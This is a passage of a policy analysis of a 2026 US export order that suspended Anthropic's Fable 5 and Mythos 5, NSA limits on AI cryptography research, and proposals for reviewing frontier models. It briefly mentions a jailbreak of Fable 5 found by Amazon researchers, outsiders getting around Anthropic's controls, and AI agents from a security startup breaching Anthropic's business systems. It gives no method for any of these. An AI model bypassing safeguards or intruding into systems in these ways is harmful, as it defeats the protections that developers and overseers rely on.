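Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreign persons, so identity checks look like an obvious remedy. Since 8 July its privacy policy has allowed it to ask users to confirm their age or identity. It published that policy on 8 June, four days before the order, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. It had also been checking some users since April, which Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* linked to its efforts against misuse. These dates don't support Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, which suggested that the company wanted the checks so it could make its two blocked models available again.

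A user selected for a check photographs a government-issued ID and may have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes under five minutes. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and keeps both images. The order barely changed these rules. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the help page, shows that Anthropic still accepted IDs from most countries nine days after the order. The main edit concerned appeals against a ban.

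These checks establish identity, which is not enough to apply an export order. A US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, because states also issue licences to foreign residents. Nor does a foreign passport prove that an order applies to its holder, who may have a green card. Anthropic would also have to ask for proof of immigration status, but its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions only age and identity.

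The policy also covers only consumer accounts, not the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform, through which other companies' software calls the model. One business account may serve thousands of people, so checking the manager who signed the contract wouldn't show who typed a prompt. A request from an automated tool may not have anyone's name attached.

If Anthropic had built a real nationality check before June, it might have kept Fable 5 running for verified Americans on consumer plans. The check would have required millions of people to hand over sensitive documents, and some honest users would have failed it. It also might not have satisfied officials, who had wanted both models withdrawn.

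### Vetted users and slower launches

Anthropic had separate versions for public and vetted users, but the letter named both, so the June shutdown covered both. Having a vetted version did later help the US institutions on the government's approved list, which regained Mythos 5 four days before Commerce lifted the remaining controls. Vetting did not speed up access for foreign partners, because Anthropic still had to coordinate their access with the government after the controls ended, as Whitford reported.

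Separate versions also disadvantage ordinary customers, who get the more restricted one. When Fable 5 returned, the older Opus 4.8 took over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

A slower launch might have helped more. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the launch. More government testing alone might not have revealed it. If Anthropic had given the finished model to Amazon and a few other large partners first, it could have repaired the safeguards before any customer depended on the model. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 worked roughly like this, although OpenAI held it at the government's request. It is unclear whether either company now sets aside a fixed period before every launch.

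Delaying a release costs a developer sales and gives rivals time to catch up. The lost sales might have been modest for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that the model was expensive to run and that Anthropic had planned to include it in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. Those weeks were partly a promotion, so postponing them would have cost less than an 18-day shutdown just after customers had started building on the model.

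Some observers feared that developers would hold back their best models altogether. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 16 June that the cloud analyst David Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, so the order did not deter it for long. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time and resources keeping regulators happy instead of building better products for customers. His prediction is harder to test.

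### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also had to explain the shutdown to investors before it listed on the stock market in November. A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. Reuters saw Anthropic's S-1 in early October (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), and the company published it on 26 October. Risks fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

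According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or extend to other models. It also admitted that its export compliance measures had not always worked, that it had reported some of its own violations to the government, and that outsiders had got around its controls. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

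Companies often warn investors that regulation could hurt them, as The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out. They have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders may sue if they leave one out. Anthropic's warning about future orders is therefore weak evidence of how likely such orders are. Its admissions about past failures are more informative because they describe things that happened.

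Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* suggested searching the filing for the word "deemed" to see whether Anthropic could already restrict access by nationality or was still working on it. A company with a working nationality check could probably keep its American customers through another order like the one in June, so it would have less revenue at risk.

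The shutdown did not delay the share sale as much as some feared. While the controls were in force, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, because it expected regulators to ask more questions about the new risk. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic listed six months before the May 2027 date.

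OpenAI's assessment of these risks is not public. It filed confidentially for a share offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and in September it ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

Disclosing a risk takes little effort, but it would not have kept any model running in June. It does help customers negotiate, because they can point to one that the supplier has acknowledged in writing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

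### A bank with programmers in three countries

Suppose a bank employs 1,000 programmers, with 600 in New York, 250 in Dublin and 150 in Bengaluru. Ninety of the New York programmers hold temporary visas. If everyone in Dublin and Bengaluru is a foreign person, the bank has 490 foreign persons and 510 programmers whom an order like the June letter would not cover. The bank's coding tools use Fable 5, and they stop working at about 10 p.m. New York time on 12 June, when it is already Saturday morning in Bengaluru.

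The bank first has to know which tools have stopped. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every direct and indirect connection to a frontier model and to check aliases, names such as "latest" that a supplier can point at a new model without asking the customer.

| Tool | How its requests reach Fable 5 | What the bank could overlook |
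|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Programmers pick the model from a menu | Staff in all three countries have the same menu |
| Code-review service from an outside vendor | The vendor's "latest" setting moved to Fable 5 at launch | The bank never chose Fable 5, and its contract doesn't mention it |
| Overnight program that repairs security flaws | Through a cloud company, using one access key for the whole bank | No employee sends the requests, so the logs don't show whose work they serve |

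A small team could probably draw up this list in a few weeks, though the bank would have to update it whenever a vendor changed models. In June, the bank could have used the list to see that night what had failed and which vendors to call, though the list would not have kept anything running. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to record when they suspended access and which substitute they used. Such records take little effort to keep and could be valuable if the government later asked whether the bank had complied.

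Foreign staff can use a model without opening it. For example, when a bank's engineer in Bengaluru finishes a piece of code, a review service might automatically send it to Fable 5 and return the model's comments to her. Anthropic would have no record of her. Greenberg Traurig warned that export rules could apply when a company's systems forward requests this way. It is doubtful that such use is legally an export, but a cautious bank would block it under an order like the June letter.

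The bank could route every request through one internal server that records which employee the request is for and can refuse it. The bank would then need to know which employees are foreign persons. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* observed that global firms might have to grant access to tools by citizenship instead of by role.

This sorting would not have helped in June, because Anthropic shut out the 510 along with the 490. It would help if a developer restored a model only for US persons. Even then, the bank might do better to move everyone to an unrestricted model. It would lose some quality, but its teams could keep using the same tools, and it wouldn't have to ask 600 people in New York about their immigration status.

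Customers can test a fallback model before they lose access to their main one. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the bank could have switched to Opus 4.8 the same evening if it had prepared. Greenberg Traurig warned that a substitute may need its own review under a company's data rules, customer commitments and industry regulations. A bank that starts this review after a shutdown could wait weeks for an answer.

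The bank can estimate how much extra work the switch would leave for its programmers by testing both models. Suppose it gives each model the same 200 tasks from past projects, and Fable 5 completes 170 while Opus 4.8 completes 140. If the tools normally handle 2,000 tasks a week, switching would leave 300 more for people. At an hour per task, each of the bank's 1,000 programmers would work an extra 18 minutes a week. With no fallback, they would have to do all 1,700 tasks that Fable 5 normally completes, which would take each of them 102 minutes a week. For ordinary programming, a tested fallback was probably the most valuable preparation for the June order, because it was cheap and would have worked within hours. It would have helped less with security work that depended on the newer model's abilities.

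No contract could have kept Fable 5 available. Legion LegalTech, which sued the government over the shutdown, had a contract for access to the model. The company accepted in its complaint that Anthropic had cut off its access only to obey the government, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. A clause requiring advance notice would not have helped much either, because Anthropic itself had only a few hours' notice.

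The bank can still negotiate over what happens after a suspension. It could ask for a refund, the right to end the contract if the model stays offline for more than a few weeks, and guaranteed capacity on an older model, since thousands of other customers will switch to that model at the same time. It should also require its vendors to name the models they use and to stop sending requests to a suspended one. These terms are easy to write, but a supplier may charge for them. In June they would have reduced the bank's losses but not restored its tools.

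**A second supplier.** IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) includes a warning from the security research firm's advisers that companies depending on a single AI supplier face an immediate risk. A second supplier means another contract, another security review and a second set of tests. How much protection the bank gets for that money depends on what the next order covers:

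| Fallback | Order on one developer's newest models, as in June | Order on all of that developer's models | Limits on all leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Works | Fails | Probably works if the limits cover only the newest models |
| Model from a second American developer | Works | Works | May fail |
| Open-weight model on the bank's own servers | Works, with weaker results | Works | Works, unless the government restricts it too |

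The same officials can restrict any American supplier, so using two does not make a bank fully safe from restrictions. Two weeks after the order on Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. An open-weight model gives the most protection because no supplier can switch it off, but the bank has to buy or rent the hardware and maintain the model itself. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which may worry a bank's regulators. For this bank, an approved older model and a small, regularly tested contract with a second developer would be a sensible compromise. An open-weight model makes more sense for work that cannot stop, such as repairing flaws in payment systems.

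### Whether companies followed the advice

The law firms' and security advisers' recommendations don't show what their clients did. The best-documented change is at the Pentagon. Roytburg reported that it announced on 15 June that it had stopped using Anthropic's models for at least two-thirds of its AI work since the dispute began, and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The figure is the Pentagon's own, and the department had reason to present the move as a success because it was in a lawsuit with Anthropic. Even so, the figure suggests that a very large customer can replace most of a supplier's work in under four months.

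The Pentagon left because of its own dispute with Anthropic, so its departure doesn't show how commercial customers responded to the export order. Those customers also had a reason to stay. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies thinking "smartly" would want as much access to these models as they could get. A company can follow both Kelly's advice and the lawyers' by using the newest model and keeping another ready, which may be why a shutdown doesn't necessarily cause a visible loss of customers.

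### Foreign buyers and governments

A company based outside the United States can take the same precautions as the bank, but it has less protection if the US government restores access for Americans first, as it did with Mythos 5. Axios predicted in June that countries and companies would start to seek alternatives. Linthicum thought foreign customers might move towards domestic models, though Roytburg said Europe had "no real answer" to the American ones. According to Zhou, Anthropic warned investors that China might restrict access to American models in response to US policy.

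These are predictions, and there is little evidence yet of how many foreign customers left. After the shutdown, European lawmakers called for a stronger AI industry of their own, which could take years and a great deal of money to build. A European model built in response would have come too late to help in June. An open-weight model was available immediately and could run on European servers, but in the summer it would have been weaker than Fable 5. That trade-off improved in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

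Rising use of Chinese open-weight models would not prove that the order drove buyers away, because those models are also cheap and improving quickly, and many companies had adopted them before June. Revenue by region would be better evidence, and Anthropic will probably have to report it now that it is a listed company. If foreign sales fell at Anthropic but not at OpenAI or Google, that would suggest buyers are wary of Anthropic's standing with the US government. A fall at all three would suggest they distrust American suppliers in general.

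## The NSA's request on cryptography research

The government's earlier interventions concerned finished models and who could use them. In autumn 2026 the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked the leading labs to stop a line of cryptography research. The agency was worried about what their unreleased models might discover.

### What the labs found

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. People rely on it when they log in to a bank, make a private call or join a Wi-Fi network. It also helps protect cars and electrical grids from hackers, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Much of it depends on calculations that a computer can do quickly but would need an impractically long time to reverse. A weakness in the mathematics lets an attacker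 reverse them faster.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company, working independently with models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, so people who use an affected method may have to replace it. Claude Mythos Preview had mostly found programming mistakes, which a software maker can patch.

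Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer, which could solve some of today's hard problems much faster than an ordinary one. The companies said that the US post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, and that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of the guesses outsiders have offered.

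A shortcut can make a code much faster to break and still leave the attack too slow to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the attacker's computer performs a billion billion steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would cut this to about 40,000 years. A second shortcut that reduced the work by the same factor would cut it to about 80 minutes. A code-breaking agency could therefore be alarmed by a result that no criminal can use yet, especially while the models are still improving.

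VandeHei (2026) wrote in the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders can't check that belief without seeing the results.

### From private warnings to public advice

According to VandeHei, the labs had been discussing the problem with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked them to pause.

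The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, Reuters' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added that Google had paused its research too.

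| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Labs privately warn the NSA and CAISI | VandeHei's reporting |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source, cited by Reuters |
| November | Google's research comes to a virtual standstill | Two unnamed sources, cited by Reuters |
| 30 November | The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | Press report |
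| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography | Public notice |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports the NSA's request | People familiar with the matter |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Public statement |
| 8 December | The NSA pushes back on the reports of a pause | The agency's response to the press |

The NSA addressed its advice of 2 December to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency also published guidance asking operators to find and stop using encryption that the government has not approved, some of which is common on websites. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies publicly backed a faster move to the new standards. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography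 researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare".

In its notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

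The two descriptions are compatible because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A diplomatic cable that has to stay secret for twenty years may be at risk today even if nobody can decrypt it until 2030. President Trump had ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June (Executive Order 14412), so the discoveries added urgency to work already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that suggests they take the findings seriously.

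### The NSA's denial

On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause the research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency had not responded to Reuters two days earlier.

A statement that the NSA isn't slowing AI does not rule out the request. Cryptography is a small part of the labs' work, and they could stop it while training new models as fast as before. The statement does contradict the broader suggestion in VandeHei's headline.

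Several newspapers and news agencies have reported a request, though some of their sources may be the same people. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention "close consultation on what to disclose and when", but no request and no pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming a request. He said on a podcast on 6 December that the government had "correctly" decided to control how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". The NSA probably asked for some kind of restraint, but it is less clear whether every lab complied. Reuters' sources said all three had paused, while VandeHei could not establish this.

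In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses before the labs did, and concedes that only people with access to classified information can answer. The NSA has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers American networks may also help it read foreign ones. The government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but Soghoian considers it biased. In this case, however, the NSA publicly urged people to replace vulnerable cryptography, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to keep exploiting the weaknesses.

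### Proposed rules and unreleased models

According to Reuters, the NSA has given the labs proposals that go beyond a pause. Under these proposals, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant findings first, and companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

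Clearances would affect foreign staff most. The labs would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict important research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. A green card exempts a researcher from the deemed-export rules but would probably not help here, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens.

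The NSA also has a growing role in testing models. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He was speaking about the voluntary review under the June executive order. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers, as Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out.

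VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, which would be stricter than the voluntary review. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he doesn't name them or explain how the government stopped them.

The claim is hard to assess because VandeHei may be counting Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the staggered release of GPT-5.6, which are already public knowledge. If he means other models, the government has blocked products without the public learning that they existed, and without the published letters and lawsuits that let outsiders examine the June order. VandeHei approves of the NSA's involvement. He argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. He also thinks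 the NSA's role probably influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, to lead a new task force on AI.

### What legal force a request has

A request from the NSA doesn't bind a company by itself. Reuters could not determine whether the agency intends its proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or who would enforce them. Existing law would support only some of the proposals.

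The Commerce Department has traditionally run controls on cryptography, and its control list already covers some technology for defeating encryption. The department could require a licence before a lab shares such technology, if unpublished, with a foreign colleague. But two American citizens who study a code together in San Francisco are not exporting anything. Export law could therefore remove foreign researchers from a team, but it is poorly suited to stopping the research.

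Classification has long applied to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't simply declare a private lab's discovery secret. That could change if the NSA paid for the work, directed it or supplied classified material, which is why the proposed small team matters. A lab might join voluntarily, but its researchers could then be bound by secrecy agreements and risk prosecution if they broke them.

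A legal ban on publishing the findings would also raise a serious free-speech problem. Daniel Bernstein argued in the 1990s that the government could not require official permission to publish encryption code. A mathematical paper is much more clearly speech than access to a hosted model is. A ban on the research itself, rather than on its publication, might be easier to defend in court. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

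A lab has good reason to comply before any of these questions reach a judge. The NSA's director decides which models fall under the voluntary review, and Commerce showed in June that it could take a product offline in an afternoon. The labs may also agree with the agency. Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said encryption is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

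### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had tried to influence private cryptography research before. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society that presenting such work at an international conference might break arms-export rules, although the agency said he had acted on his own. In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted the order after protests.

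The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980, and in 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or not publish it, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and opposed any restraints on research outside the government.

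A case from 1989 shows that such a system can persuade a company to withhold research but can fail if one person outside the arrangement publishes it. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had designed two new ciphers, and the company submitted his paper to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied even though the request had no legal force. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

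The 1980s review dealt with finished papers, and researchers knew how it worked. The reported request of 2026 covered experiments whose results nobody had seen, and its terms are private. It may also be more effective in the short run, because the NSA could reach the leading American models by contacting three companies, whereas academic cryptographers worked at many universities.

The NSA's fear has also partly reversed since 1980, when it worried that academics would publish codes too strong for it to break. In 2026 it worries that private models will break codes that Americans rely on.

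### Secrecy and the case against slowing research

The first argument for secrecy is that a mathematical result is easy to steal. A model's weights fill large files and need expensive hardware, but the idea behind an attack might fit on a few pages. Intelligence officials feared that China could take the labs' work and build on it, VandeHei reports, and the labs are responsible for their own security. Secrecy also matters because replacing cryptography takes years. A rival could learn where to look from just the name of an affected algorithm, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries along with the methods.

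Secrecy makes the repair harder, though. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, issued a statement on 3 December that named no algorithms, so a hospital with hundreds of old devices knows it should hurry but not which to replace first. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Bitcoin, whose security depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning.

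Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement to support the point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from finding the same things. They also explained that cryptographers attack their own systems because people trust methods that have survived many attempts to break them. A pause stops those attempts by the researchers most likely to report a success. Castro (2026) likewise argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans and their government more exposed.

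One source told Reuters that the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause could use up about two-thirds of the American lead on this problem. That assumes Chinese labs are working on it with similar skill, which is unknown. Soghoian said there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", a comment that The Next Web's *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (2026) used as a headline.

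The choice depends largely on how a hostile government would most likely learn of a new attack. If it would soon discover the attack with its own models, a pause in the United States would mainly delay the warning to defenders. If it would have to steal the result from an American lab, a pause would offer some protection, because the lab would have no result to steal. A small, well-guarded team could continue the search with fewer people able to leak the findings. But fewer people would also be available to check the mathematics, and defenders would have to trust the NSA to pass on what the team found.

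## Proposals for one rule for the whole industry

The NSA's request concerned three labs and Commerce's June letter only one. Several proposals would replace such case-by-case steps with a single procedure for every frontier model developer. They differ on who checks the evidence, whether the government can stop a model, and how a company can object. At least one senior official thinks existing powers are enough.

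### Emil Michael's case for existing powers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, agreed in an October interview with The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and added that the executive branch has other tools, including the Justice Department.

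Michael's main example is the June order. By his account, Anthropic refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. He said people could count on the administration "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

Speed is the best argument for his position. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, a 30-day procedure would be too slow, whereas Commerce can send a letter the same afternoon. But two hours is very little time to test a jailbreak, and the government has not published any test it ran that day. Michael also presents export controls as a tool against companies that don't cooperate, but a developer with a bad relationship with the Pentagon could still have a safe model.

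He also distrusts developers who call for regulation. He describes them as asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals won't get there first.

### A review agency with graded powers

A week after the June order, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) criticized the lack of a neutral way to settle the dispute over Fable 5. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposed one in July. He wants Congress to create an agency that can evaluate models and to write a narrow emergency power for acting on its findings. Without that power, officials would go back to export law, and they would base their orders on unchecked claims if there were no agency to evaluate the models.

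The agency would grow out of CAISI, but its leaders would serve fixed terms and its budget would have legal protection. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, and outside evaluators would validate the results. If someone reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary order, and would have to give the company a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and the company could go to court.

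The response would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

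Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers probe their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking one claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. That should work for a jailbreak that testers can repeat, but no test of the model could confirm a suspicion like the reported one about Chinese access to Mythos.

CAISI could not do this job today. Rasser says it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, and he proposes borrowing specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories. His plan includes conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for agency staff who want to move to industry, but no rule on AI labs' foreign employees.

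### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy outline from November 2026 with no named author, objects that companies currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the framework, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would instead define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and publish the levels within six months.

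The AI levels are based on biosafety rules, which require stricter containment in laboratories that handle more dangerous pathogens. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction. That is broader than the classified test under the June executive order, which measures only hacking.

Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would have full access to models and facilities and would check safeguards during development. Their work would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions.

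The framework also covers military AI. Models for high-risk missions would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability. Existing protections for makers of military equipment may shield them from it.

A published scale would let a developer see beforehand what its model would need, which the classified threshold does not. The outline is much vaguer about enforcement. It doesn't specify whether examiners could delay a release, how quickly they would have to decide, or where a company could challenge them. It also doesn't specify which employees could work on a model at the highest level, although a hazard scale could include such rules, just as high-security biology laboratories restrict who may enter.

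Six months also looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier OpenAI blueprint, found that the blueprint's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The same problem applies here, because scientists can measure how a pathogen spreads and how often it kills but have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape control.

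### Changing the June order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, would keep the voluntary review and the classified test. Liu's main objection is that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners", based on the functions they perform.

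This proposal would be the easiest to adopt because it changes an existing process instead of creating an agency. The criteria could have helped during the GPT-5.6 preview, when companies outside the first 20 or so had no published standard to consult. The assessors don't take money from developers, but they do take it from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent than they first appear. Anthropic, which is still in court with the Pentagon, might doubt their impartiality.

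| | Review agency | Hazard levels and examiners | Changed June order | Existing export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new independent agency | Agencies set the levels and examiners check them | Federal agencies, after an outside assessment | The Commerce Department |
| Evidence | Validated tests and written findings | Tests and inspections inside the company | A classified test that outside experts check | Whatever officials consider sufficient |
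| Speed | 30 days before release, 72 hours in an emergency | Continuous checks, with no deadline for a decision | Up to 30 days, plus time for the assessors | Hours |
| Appeal | The courts | None described | Agencies keep the final decision | Very limited |
| Staff | No rule on foreign employees | No rule on foreign employees | Criteria for organisations, not individuals | Can exclude every foreign person |

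### 12 June under two of the proposals

If Rasser's agency had existed in June, Fable 5 would have gone through a 30-day review before launch, and Amazon would have sent its jailbreak to the agency instead of mentioning it to White House officials. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June. If the agency had opened an emergency review at that time, the agency would have had until 1 p.m. on Monday. Fable 5 would probably have stayed online over the weekend while testers tried Amazon's technique on it and on rival models.

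If they had found that other public models could do the same, as Anthropic later reported, the agency would have ordered a patch and monitoring, and customers would have kept the model. If the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, the agency could have limited Fable 5 to vetted users, with a written decision due by mid-July. The real order ended on 30 June, so a restriction under Rasser's plan could have lasted longer, but Anthropic would have had written reasons and a judge to review them.

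The drawback of this approach is the delay over the weekend. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers would have had three more days to use it.

Under the November framework, examiners would already have been at Anthropic and would have known its safeguards before the launch. They could have repeated Amazon's test there that Friday, so both sides would have argued from the same result. Whether Fable 5 passed would then have depended on the requirements for its hazard level. It would have passed if they called for resistance to universal jailbreaks, because nobody had found one. If the model had to block every piece of hacking help, it would have failed, and other leading models probably would have too.

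Neither proposal would necessarily have prevented Lutnick's letter. Rasser would add a new emergency power but does not propose repealing the old one, and the framework doesn't mention export law. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* does address export controls, arguing that they should not be a "black box" operating alongside AI law. Congress would have to hold export orders to the same standards as other AI rules. Otherwise Commerce could bar foreigners from a model that the new agency had just cleared.

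### Protecting the labs themselves

A rule about releases does not protect a model from theft before its launch. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This makes economic sense because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign government steals its weights, so it may spend less on protection than the country needs.

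Anthropic suffered an intrusion in October 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

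The intrusion is weak evidence that an attacker could have stolen a model, because Anthropic says the agents never reached one. But salary records and private messages would help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to bribe or threaten, and a law that protected only model weights would not cover that information.

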